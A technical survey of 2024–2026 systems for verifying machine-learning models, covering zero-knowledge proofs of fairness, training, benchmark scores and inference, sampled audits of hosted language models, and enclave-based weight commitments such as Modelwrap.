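Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, returned to proofs about one person's neighborhood. Their system, PANDA, proves that small changes to an input can't change the model's answer. It calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's output that hold for all inputs within a chosen distance, and carries these limits through the network instead of searching region by region. The proof succeeds if the limits show that no other answer can score higher than the current one.

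PANDA's computation grows with the cube of the number of units per layer, whereas FairProof's can grow exponentially. On a network with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took 4 to 6 minutes to create a proof and 10 to 14 seconds to check it. When Zhong and colleagues ran FairProof on a much smaller image-recognition network with 20 units per hidden layer, it finished none of five attempts. Four ran for more than an hour and one used over 512 gigabytes of memory. The code for FairProof's preparation phase had not been released, so Zhong and colleagues wrote their own version. On FairProof's Adult network, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, but PANDA's proof was about 200 times larger.

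The bank commits to the model's weights and to the limits for every unit. To turn the result into a fairness certificate, the bank would have to repeat the proof for each value of the sensitive feature and show that the decisions agree. A failed proof wouldn't show that the model is unfair, because the limits can be too loose to settle the question.

PANDA isn't ready to protect a real bank's model. The version that Zhong and colleagues tested leaves out the zero-knowledge part, which they expect to increase the time by only a small constant factor. It also rounds the numbers, and they have not proved that a valid proof still guarantees the property after rounding. Azkaban, another 2026 system, has such a guarantee, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and produces much larger proofs.

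PANDA's commitments also depend on the elliptic curve BN254, which is not one of the two large curves that the NSA's December advisory still allows. If curves of this size are as weak as Valsorda suspects, a bank with enough computing power could open its published commitment to a different model. FairZK's commitments use error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves, so this attack would not affect them.

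## ZkAudit and the link between the audited model and the deployed one

FairProof certifies one property, which its designers chose in advance, but outsiders often have other questions. A photographer may want to know whether a company trained its model on her pictures, and a director may suspect a website of hiding his film. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit for such cases. The provider commits once to its model and training data. Outsiders can then ask any question that a computer can answer using the model and data, and the provider proves its answer without revealing either.

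Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered three alternatives. The provider could publish everything, so that anyone could repeat the training, but this would reveal the model. It could show everything to a third party, but the two sides can rarely agree on one. It could also train the model in a secure computation with other parties. For a small image network, they estimated that this might take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in transfer fees.

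### Proving where the weights came from

ZkAudit's first phase takes place before anyone asks a question:

1. The provider commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
2. Public random numbers determine the order in which the training uses the examples.
3. The provider trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and creates zero-knowledge proofs that it carried out every step correctly.
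4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The order of the examples is random because a dishonest provider could otherwise use it to plant hidden behavior in a model. As in the visa lottery, the provider has to commit before the order is drawn. ZkAudit can also derive the order from the Merkle root of the examples, but then the provider could try slightly different datasets until it got an order it liked.

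A proof of training shows that a committed model came from a committed dataset through a stated training method. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined the idea and presented a system for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function. Training on 4 gigabytes of data took about 1 second, while the proof took about 9 minutes, plus an hour of checks on the data.

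Neural networks take more work. In each training step, the computer runs the model on some examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly:

w′ = w + η · Δw

Here Δw is the direction of the adjustment and η is a small number such as 0.01. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the provider has to scale and round the weights. Careless rounding can erase small adjustments. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest whole number, instead of always rounding down, raised the accuracy of three image models by 10 to 11 percentage points. Image models trained in ZkAudit's arithmetic came within 0.7 points of the accuracy of normally trained ones.

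### A censorship audit from request to proof

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a film recommender using MovieLens, a public dataset with about 900,000 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. The model describes each user and each film with 100 numbers and combines them in two small layers to predict a rating. It has about 1 million weights in total.

Suppose the director thinks the website is hiding his film from a user who would probably like it. The audit could go like this:

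1. The director sends the provider a function F. It runs the committed model on his film and on a random sample of other films, and returns the share that the model rates lower for this user.
2. The provider runs F on its secret weights and gets 90%.
3. It publishes this figure with a proof that F gives 90% for the weights behind the commitment.
4. The director checks the proof and compares the result with what the website shows the user.

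If the model rates the film above 90% of the others but the user never sees it, something other than the committed model must be affecting the recommendations.

With 90% confidence, a $0.42 audit of 600 sampled films gives the share to within 5 percentage points, and a $10.59 audit of 14,979 gives it to within 1 point. The paper's price of $1.286 an hour for a rented machine implies that the audits took about 20 minutes and 8 hours, or 2 seconds per film. Rating all 3,706 films for a single user would have cost only about $2.60 and given an exact answer, so the larger sample makes sense only for a bigger catalog or a question about many users.

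These prices don't include the proof of training. The most expensive audit in the paper required training the recommender twice, to see how a change in the inputs or settings would affect its recommendations, and cost $8,456. Nearly all of this was for proving the training, so one such proof costs about $4,200. It would take four and a half months on one machine, but the provider can divide the work among many.

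The director doesn't need the proof of training, because his question is only about the weights. The photographer needs it because the provider could otherwise commit to a dataset without her pictures and to weights it trained on another dataset that includes them. In a test of this kind of audit, comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's image cost $108.

For large models, proofs of training are still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a faster method, in which the trainer keeps a signed record of every step and has to replay a few steps chosen at random. With a model of 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% longer. The record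 can also show whether the trainer used a particular example. But the fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter an obfuscated program running on its own machines, which is a weaker basis than a mathematical proof.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against manipulated training data. The provider can also refuse to answer, and probably would if F returned the training data itself.

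ZkAudit doesn't automatically show that the deployed model is the audited one. A user could send a function that runs the committed model on one input, and the resulting proof would amount to a proof of inference, but ZkAudit doesn't require the provider to attach such a proof to its everyday answers.

### A benchmark score with the model's hash attached

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, designed a system that covers both the audit and later use. The provider runs its model on a benchmark, proves that each answer came from weights with the hash H(W), and publishes the score together with the hash. When a user later receives an answer, the provider can prove that it came from weights with the same hash. If the hashes match, the user is getting answers from the model that was scored. With Llama 4, by contrast, the version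 scored on LMArena was different from the one released.

The provider can publish all the model's benchmark answers, or only the score with an additional proof. The full set of answers lets outsiders calculate other figures, such as the accuracy for each group of people, but competitors could use it to train a copy of the model. If only the score is published, a high overall score can hide poor results for one group.

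South and colleagues tried the system on several kinds of model:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3 seconds |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds |
| Decoder that generates images of faces | 1.07 million | 2.4 minutes |
| nanoGPT, a small modern language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes |

The time a proof takes depends more on the number of calculations than on the number of weights, so nanoGPT takes much longer than the larger image decoder. nanoGPT also needs a separate proof for every token, so a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine.

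South and colleagues therefore suggest giving users their answers immediately and proving them later, perhaps only when a user asks. They point out that a late proof shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but not that it did. This makes no difference to a loan applicant if the model always gives the same decision for the same application, but it matters for a language model that picks its words partly at random, because many different answers are possible.

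ZkAudit and this system both use commitments that depend on pairings, so the doubts about elliptic curves since December 2026 apply to both. ZkAudit can also use commitments that don't need pairings, but these still rely on elliptic curves.

South and colleagues also acknowledge that hashes can't stop a provider from training a model specifically to do well on the benchmark and then giving that same model to everyone. All the hashes would match, but the model might do badly on the questions that users actually ask.

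### What a passed audit guarantees

Luck and colleagues developed a security definition that accounts for this problem. It involves a provider, an auditor and, after the audit, a client who checks answers against the approved commitment. The provider may cheat in any way and choose any weights and training data. The auditor follows the rules but may try to learn more about the model than it should.

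An audit's proof covers a fixed set of test cases, but the client cares about how the model handles new cases. That is how one of Luck and colleagues' models could score above 99% in its audit and below 30% on fresh data.

The definition has four requirements. The first two, that the commitment be binding and the audit be zero-knowledge, are familiar. The third is that a model that meets the standard on fresh cases should pass with high probability, and the fourth is that a model that misses it on fresh cases by more than a stated margin should fail with high probability. This last requirement is new, because earlier definitions covered only the test set. It needs a margin because no finite test can reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 5.1%.

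Luck and colleagues then examined nine earlier systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of them, the provider supplies the data the certificate depends on. Two of these certify fairness, and one certifies that training protected people's privacy. The other three certify accuracy. Their designers don't specify when the provider first sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which the provider would already know.

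The other three systems resist the problem. FairProof certifies each customer's own application and needs no test set, and OATH can audit the provider's answers to real customers. In the third, a 2022 system by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the provider first commits to its model and the client commits to a test set. The client reveals the test cases only after both have paid a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

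Luck and colleagues didn't include ZkAudit or verifiable evaluations among the nine. By the same standard, a score on a public benchmark gives little assurance, even with a hash attached. ZkAudit can do better because the outsider sends F after the provider has committed, and F can contain new test cases. But ZkAudit doesn't require new cases, so an outsider who sends a well-known benchmark gets no more protection than the public benchmark score gives.

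### Commit first, then draw the test cases

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is a protocol with a fixed order:

1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the population that the model will serve, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on these cases.

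The cases must be independent of the training data as well as the model. Drawing them after the commitment is not enough if they come from an old public dataset, because the provider may have trained on all of it.

The auditor also has to decide how many cases to draw. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a tolerance. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The auditor could make two mistakes: failing a model whose true error rate is at most t, or passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. For any given model, the probability of a mistake is at most

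2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose an auditor wants a lender's model to be wrong in at most 5% of cases, and tests it on 10,000 fresh cases with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The model passes if it makes at most 700 errors. The formula gives 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%, so a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.07% chance of passing.

| Fresh cases | Tolerance | Highest error rate that passes | A model above this error rate will almost certainly fail | Chance of a mistake, at most |
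|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points | 10% | 15% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | 7% | 0.07% |

Halving the tolerance takes four times as many cases, but large samples are necessary only for detecting small differences. A model that is right 30% of the time has less than a 2 in a billion chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 fresh cases right, so even a sample that small would expose a gap as large as the one Luck and colleagues found.

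Fairness audits need more data because the auditor has to estimate approval rates for two groups. The margin doubles to 4δ, and the number of cases in the smaller group determines how reliable the result is. To keep the margin at 4 percentage points, with at most a 0.13% chance of a mistake, the auditor needs 40,000 cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, the auditor has to draw about 400,000 people at random.

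The provider has to prove the model's result on every case. Proving 10,000 cases would take about five and a half hours at 2 seconds each, as with the film recommender. It would take 322 days with nanoGPT in South and colleagues' system, even if each answer were a single token.

Liang and colleagues applied the same order of events to larger language models. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable results. The provider then commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the texts. Although the system's name refers to proofs of training, it proves how the finished model performs, not how the provider trained it. For a model with 13 billion weights, they estimate that a proof for a text of 512 tokens would take 131 seconds on one graphics processor. They added up the times for the separate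 operations to get this figure, so a complete proof might take longer. At this speed, 10,000 such texts would take about 15 days.

### Why the auditor needs new cases every time

The provider sees the test cases during the audit, so if the auditor reused them for the next version of the model, the provider would know them before committing to that version. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor collect new cases for every audit, use secure computation to hide the cases from the provider, or continuously audit the answers that real customers receive.

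Collecting new loan cases can be slow because an auditor measuring accuracy has to find out who repaid, which may take years. An audit that only compares two groups' approval rates is easier because it needs the loan applications but not whether the loans were repaid.

A provider that fails an audit could also change its model slightly, commit again and ask for another. In the worst case, a bad model with a 0.07% chance of passing each time would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Auditors should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

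Even a properly conducted audit covers only the model's average behavior and, like OATH's, can easily miss a rule that affects very few people.

Fresh cases can't settle questions about training data. Whether a model protects the privacy of the people in its training data depends on how the provider trained it, and the provider chooses that data. A proof of training doesn't solve this. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) points out that research on such proofs generally assumes the committed dataset is honest. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records so the provider could prove that each came from a different person, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

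### What comes before the questions

The lender must commit to everything that affects a decision, including the rounding, before it learns the test cases. South and colleagues mention that rounding for the proof can change a model's outputs by a few percent. If the lender proves its results with rounded weights but makes decisions with the original ones, it has deployed a slightly different model from the one that passed. If the audit concerns the training data, the lender must commit to that too.

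The auditor should choose the population, the number of cases and the pass mark in advance, so that neither side can adjust the standard to suit the result. The auditor must not choose the test cases until the provider has committed to a model.

If the lender retrains its model the day after the audit, the certificate applies only to the old weights, and the whole sequence has to start again.

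## Language models: proving every answer or checking a sample

South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 weights. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, more than a million times as many, and a typical answer contains hundreds of tokens. A provider that wants to show that such answers came from the model it committed to needs either a much faster proof system or a way to make cheating risky while proving only a few answers.

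### From a neuron to an equation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write the basic step of a neural network as

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The output of a unit, called its activation, is aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where the aᵢ are the activations of the units that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a non-linear function. If a unit has inputs 4, 5 and 1 and weights 2, −1 and 3, the weighted sum is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6, and its activation is φ(6). A proof of inference has to show that every such equation holds for the committed weights, from the prompt to the chosen token.

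The weighted sums are the easier part, because the checker doesn't have to repeat them. Many recent systems use the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17.

1. The provider splits the list into halves, which add up to 8 and 9. It sends the straight line that equals 8 at X = 0 and 9 at X = 1, which is 8 + X. The checker confirms that 8 + 9 = 17.
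2. The checker picks a random number, say 4. The line equals 12 there.
3. The provider merges the two halves by taking −3 times the first and 4 times the second. This gives −9 + 8 = −1 and −15 + 28 = 13. It now has to show that these two numbers add up to 12.
4. The two sides repeat the process until one number is left, and the checker compares it with the commitment.

If the provider had claimed 18, it would have had to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so at a random X the false line almost certainly has the wrong value. That leaves the provider with another false claim to prove in the next round, and this repeats until the last number doesn't match the commitment. A list of a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds. The same method works for sums of products, such as those in a neural network, with curves instead of lines.

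Non-linear functions take more work because they often have no short equation in whole numbers. The provider instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system whose table has 67 million rows.

Softmax is usually the slowest of these functions to prove. A language model uses it to calculate how much attention each token should give to the others. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, from about 262,000 for 512 tokens to 268 million for 16,384. Liang and colleagues found that softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on four models with just over a billion weights each, even on texts of only 512 tokens.

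The provider also has to store all these values while it makes the proof. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counted about 600 billion values, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates values instead of keeping them. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkGPT, and found that using more than 16 threads did not speed up proving because the processor was waiting for data from memory.

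Proof systems save time by using small numbers, but this can let a provider cheat. Their arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, as a clock wraps around at 12. If a sum could exceed p, a provider could replace it with a value smaller by p, and the equation would still hold. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a large model can reach a quarter of that, so Sable has to prove a limit on the size of every intermediate value.

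### Rounding that changes from run to run

A proof also needs a fixed calculation to check, and language models on graphics chips don't have one. The rounding differences that could change a borderline loan decision can arise even between two runs on the same chip, because the order of additions may depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too.

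Most systems avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. That version always gives the same result, but it is a slightly different model. Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

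This loss of accuracy doesn't matter for model uniformity if the provider gives everybody the whole-number version, but it matters a lot if the provider serves the original and proves the whole-number version afterward. At 86.3% agreement per token, and assuming the disagreements are independent, a 100-token answer from an honest provider would match the whole-number version's answer less than one time in a million.

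In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) raises this objection to all existing full proofs of inference. He adds that when a provider occasionally fails to produce a proof, the failure itself can leak information, because it depends on the hidden calculation.

### What the systems of 2026 can prove

Newer systems are usually compared with two earlier ones. zkLLM, from 2024, produced a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The text was 2,048 tokens long, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The system that Qu, Sun and colleagues presented in *zkGPT* produced a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in about 25 seconds.

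Neither figure is the time to prove a complete answer, according to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as focused on components such as softmax. Its own system covers every token of an answer. Because the text already exists when the proof begins, the system doesn't have to repeat the step-by-step writing and only has to show that the text is the correct output.

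DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 500-token answer would take almost six minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

Sable is faster on a larger model. On one graphics chip, it proved a text of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length and number of texts. The proof covers where the answer stops and any random choice of tokens. The random numbers depend on a value the user supplies, so the provider can't generate ten answers and send the one it likes best.

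But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now the system suits only open models.

Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies built FlashProve for secret models. They announced it in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. According to Solberg, they converted a third party's 4-bit copy of the weights into a whole-number model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single H100 graphics chip handles about 110 tokens per second. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove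 which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick had previously taken 14.3 hours.

As Solberg explains, FlashProve by default processes a text of 1,024 tokens to check only the next token, so at 110 tokens per second it checks about one token every nine seconds. It reaches this speed only when working on 24 texts at once. For a single text, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking a server's calculations from the user's own device, gives a time of 58.8 seconds.

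FlashProve can also check every token of an answer, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the model's first choice. It doesn't check random sampling. If the provider cuts an answer short, the proof is still valid for the shorter answer. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress".

Other systems prove one layer at a time. *NanoZK* (2026) links the proofs with hashes, so each layer's output must match the next layer's input. Separate machines can generate the proofs in parallel. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that NanoZK's measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128. The figure of 68 seconds to prove a layer of width 768, the size used in the smallest GPT-2, is a projection. At that rate, proving that model's 12 layers one after another would take about 14 minutes.

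A user who doesn't check all the layers gets a much weaker guarantee. If the provider changed one layer out of 12 and the user checked three at random, the user would miss the change three times out of four. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that allows this kind of risk in order to handle Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, although the result at that size comes from a single run.

| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time or speed | Hides the weights |
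|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One token | About 25 seconds | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Whole answer | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | Whole answer | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | By default, the next token after 1,024 others | 58.8 seconds for a single text | Yes |
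| NanoZK | Test layers up to width 128 | One layer | 68 seconds at width 768 (projected) | Yes |

The startup Attestable has announced something close to the missing combination. It reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with zero-knowledge proofs that take less than a second to check. But in August, noze noted that the company had not named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't work out how hard its proofs would be to forge.

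FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes, so the recent doubts about elliptic curves don't affect them. FlashProve's designers also wrote computer-checked proofs that its protocol is secure. These security proofs don't cover the software that generates FlashProve's proofs about a model's answers, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the software matches the protocol exactly.

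FlashProve's commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 60 commitments daily. Each commitment hides the weights, so users couldn't tell whether two commitments contained the same model unless the provider proved that too. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root that works for any number of proofs.

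A valid proof against private weights doesn't show how large the effective model is, as Gong, Liu and Li demonstrated in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026).

### An undercover auditor

Proving every answer would multiply a provider's computing bill by at least 40, even with the fastest of these systems. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose proving only a few answers. Their system also lets the provider keep its normal software, including its rounding errors.

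1. Before launch, the provider publishes a hash of its model in full precision.
2. For every request, it runs its usual, faster version of the model and logs the scores from which it chose each token. It sends the user the answer, the number of tokens it is charging for, and a hash of the logged scores.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. As soon as an answer arrives, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof.
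4. The provider runs the request again with the full-precision model and proves how far the logged scores were from the full-precision ones at each token. It also proves that the logged scores lead to the answer it sent and the number of tokens it charged for.

In the second run, the provider makes the full-precision model follow the original answer word for word. Otherwise, one harmless rounding error could make the two texts diverge, and comparing their scores would be pointless. The hash in the second step stops the provider from inventing better scores once it knows it is being audited.

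The paper's main measure of distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the served model gave "blue" 60% and "green" 40%, and the full-precision model gave them 55% and 45%, the distance would be (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. Guo and colleagues found that the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens with Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, at 1.7% when they stored the weights in 8 bits, and at 11% when they used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 instead.

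The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a limit. Guo and colleagues set these thresholds to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing most of the bad answers. They estimate that the auditor would flag fewer than 1 honest answer in 100,000. It caught 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions and 42% to 99% of answers from smaller models, depending on the model and the type of question.

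Logging and hashing the scores slowed the service by 1% at most. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer. Guo and colleagues present the system as an alternative to graphics chips with security features, but their prototype repeats the calculation in a protected area of an ordinary processor instead of using a zero-knowledge proof, so the auditor has to trust the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust but would probably take longer.

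### How many audits it takes

Suppose a provider cheats on a share α of requests and an audit catches a bad answer with probability d. The chance that N random audits all miss is (1 − αd)ᴺ. To bring it down to 5%, the auditor needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − αd)

Guo and colleagues calculate the number of audits needed, N, when a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of a bad answer has only a 1% chance of catching it. In that case αd = 0.001 and N is about 3,000, however many requests the service handles. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 audits would add little work.

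If a provider swaps the model on 1 request in 100,000, αd falls to one in 10 million, and N rises to about 30 million. Each audit takes 400 times the normal running time, so those audits would take as long as answering 12 billion requests. The table gives the number of audits for other cases.

| Share of requests swapped | 1% chance of catching a bad answer | 40% chance | Certain to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
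| 10% | 3,000 | 74 | 29 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 750 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 30 million | 750,000 | 300,000 |

The last column applies to exact proofs, such as Sable's. Even with those, finding a swap on 1 request in 100,000 takes 300,000 audits, because an audit can detect the swap only if it happens to check a swapped answer.

The formula also assumes that honest answers never cause an alarm. If 1 in 100,000 honest answers did, 30 million audits would produce about 300 false alarms and only 3 real ones. The number of false alarms would vary by about 17 by chance, which would hide the 3 real ones. An auditor who knew the false-alarm rate exactly would need about 6 billion audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra alarms at the 5% significance level.

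When cheating is common, false alarms are much less of a problem. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider if more than three answers look bad. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in 10 million. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests, with a 1% chance of being caught each time, would fail on about 35% of days. Its chance of passing every day for a month would be about 2 in a million.

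### Saving money and singling people out

Under these audits, a provider can save little money by substituting a smaller model. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day for a month, has a 40% chance of catching each answer from a smaller model, and never raises a false alarm. To have an even chance of going undetected for the month, the provider could use the smaller model for only about 1 request in 52,000. If the smaller model needed 90% less computing, this would reduce the provider's computing bill by less than 0.002%.

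A provider could stay within the same limit and still try to influence particular people. On a service with a billion requests a day, 1 in 52,000 is about 19,000 requests, enough to answer every question from several hundred journalists or officials.

Even this understates the problem, because it assumes the auditor is as likely as anyone else to receive a bad answer. As with outside tests, an auditor whose account isn't targeted would find nothing wrong, however many answers it checked.

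Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks in which the provider spends more computing to serve users a different model. They assume that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of requests and is trying to cut costs or overcharge. The assumption about motive is reasonable for a reseller that replaces an expensive model with a cheap one. But a government or company that wanted to mislead a few people would probably consider the cost of running a second model trivial.

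Letting every user demand an audit would help. If the provider used a smaller model for one person and each check had a 40% chance of catching it, five checks would catch it 92% of the time. But users would have to suspect something first, and the provider would have to limit checks to keep the cost down. A second model of the same size, with slightly different training, might also be harder to detect than the smaller ones Guo and colleagues tested.

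### Committing to the steps behind each answer

Several other schemes are meant to check individual answers without too much computation. The provider commits to part of the calculation behind an answer, and a checker then asks to see a few randomly chosen pieces. The schemes differ mainly in what the provider commits to and who needs the weights.

| Scheme | What the provider commits to with each answer | Who needs the weights |
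|---|---|---|
| TensorCommitments | The activations in the model's layers | The checker, who receives the published model |
| Committed feature traces | The 32 strongest features for each token, at one layer | Whoever prepares the reference values |
| Sampled execution traces | All the activations | The provider, which reveals a few weights in each check |

In all three, the provider commits before the checker chooses what to see. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, explains why the order matters. In an earlier scheme, the request for evidence came only after the provider had answered. A dishonest provider could answer the user with a cheap model, wait for the request, and then run the promised model just to produce the evidence.

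*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commitments add less than 1% to the time it takes to run Llama 2. The checker examines the layers that seem to matter most to the output and doesn't have to run the model. Because the scheme publishes the weights, it is useful for an open model on someone else's server but not for a model whose weights must stay secret.

Liu's scheme uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into features that are often easier to interpret. The checker compares some of the provider's features with reference values prepared earlier from the promised model. In tests with models of up to 9 billion weights, the check caught all 17 attempts to substitute another model, including those that used models further trained to imitate the promised one. Committing added at most 2.1% to the running time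 when the provider handled 32 requests together.

The commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the calculation that produced the answer. As Liu acknowledges, a provider could answer with one model and run the promised model alongside it to supply the features. This would take about as much computing as running the promised model honestly, so it would save no money. Like IMMACULATE, the scheme therefore works better against a provider that wants to save money than against one willing to pay for two models.

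Anchuri and colleagues check the neuron equation directly. The client picks a random unit in the last layer, asks the provider for its activation, inputs and weights, and checks that they satisfy the equation. It then picks one of those inputs at random, checks the unit that produced it in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the original question. The client holds only a commitment to the weights, which it uses to check that the provider has revealed the right ones.

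They first considered checking units at random throughout the network. In their experiments, differences between two models typically appeared only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. A path from the output back to the input always includes the later layers and ends at a question the provider can't alter.

Each proof takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the check exposed every substitute model that behaved very differently. The theory covers only such substitutes, so a model with a slight bias might pass. Each check also reveals some of the weights, and Anchuri and colleagues leave a zero-knowledge version to future work.

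FlashProve-Next, Song's system, combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so outsiders can check answers without the weights. The provider runs its model as usual, commits to the steps behind an answer, and proves a random selection of them. The proof of each step starts from the values the provider actually had, so rounding errors can't build up. The check allows only as much error as normal rounding would cause in that step.

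FlashProve-Next checks each answer separately, so it should catch a provider that uses a different model for one user's entire answer. But by default, a provider could skip almost half the computing in each part of the check, or replace almost half the tokens, and the proof would still be valid. Lowering the allowed share to 10% would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make proving take 6.6 times as much work. The prototype already takes 450 seconds with a smaller set of samples, on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

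Song chose the default with cost-cutting in mind, because replacing half the tokens saves at most half the computing and requires keeping both models in memory. But a provider that wanted to change someone's mind might need to replace only a few words.

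## Modelwrap: hardware that can load only the committed weights

Secure hardware can tie every answer to a model without a proof of the computation, so nobody has to choose which answers to check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found weaknesses in tests run from outside the provider. The text classifiers they trained to distinguish four models from their quantized copies did no better than chance. They saw secure hardware as a promising alternative, but one that only works if providers adopt it.

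Tinfoil uses this kind of commitment commercially in Modelwrap, which it described in February 2026. The company runs models in secure enclaves, whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. Ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loads at startup, so Modelwrap extends it to the weights, which the server loads later.

Modelwrap keeps the weights on a separate disk and includes only their hash in what the processor measures at start-up. Tinfoil decided against putting the weights in the measured system image because every model would then need its own copy of the whole system.

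### From the weights to the user's check

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It fixes the file layout and the packing software, so anyone who repeats the process gets identical bytes.
2. It splits the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes their Merkle root, which serves as the commitment.
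3. Tinfoil writes the root into a public configuration file and puts that file's hash into the options that the operating system receives at start-up. The processor measures these options, so a different root would change the signed report.
4. When the server loads the model, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.
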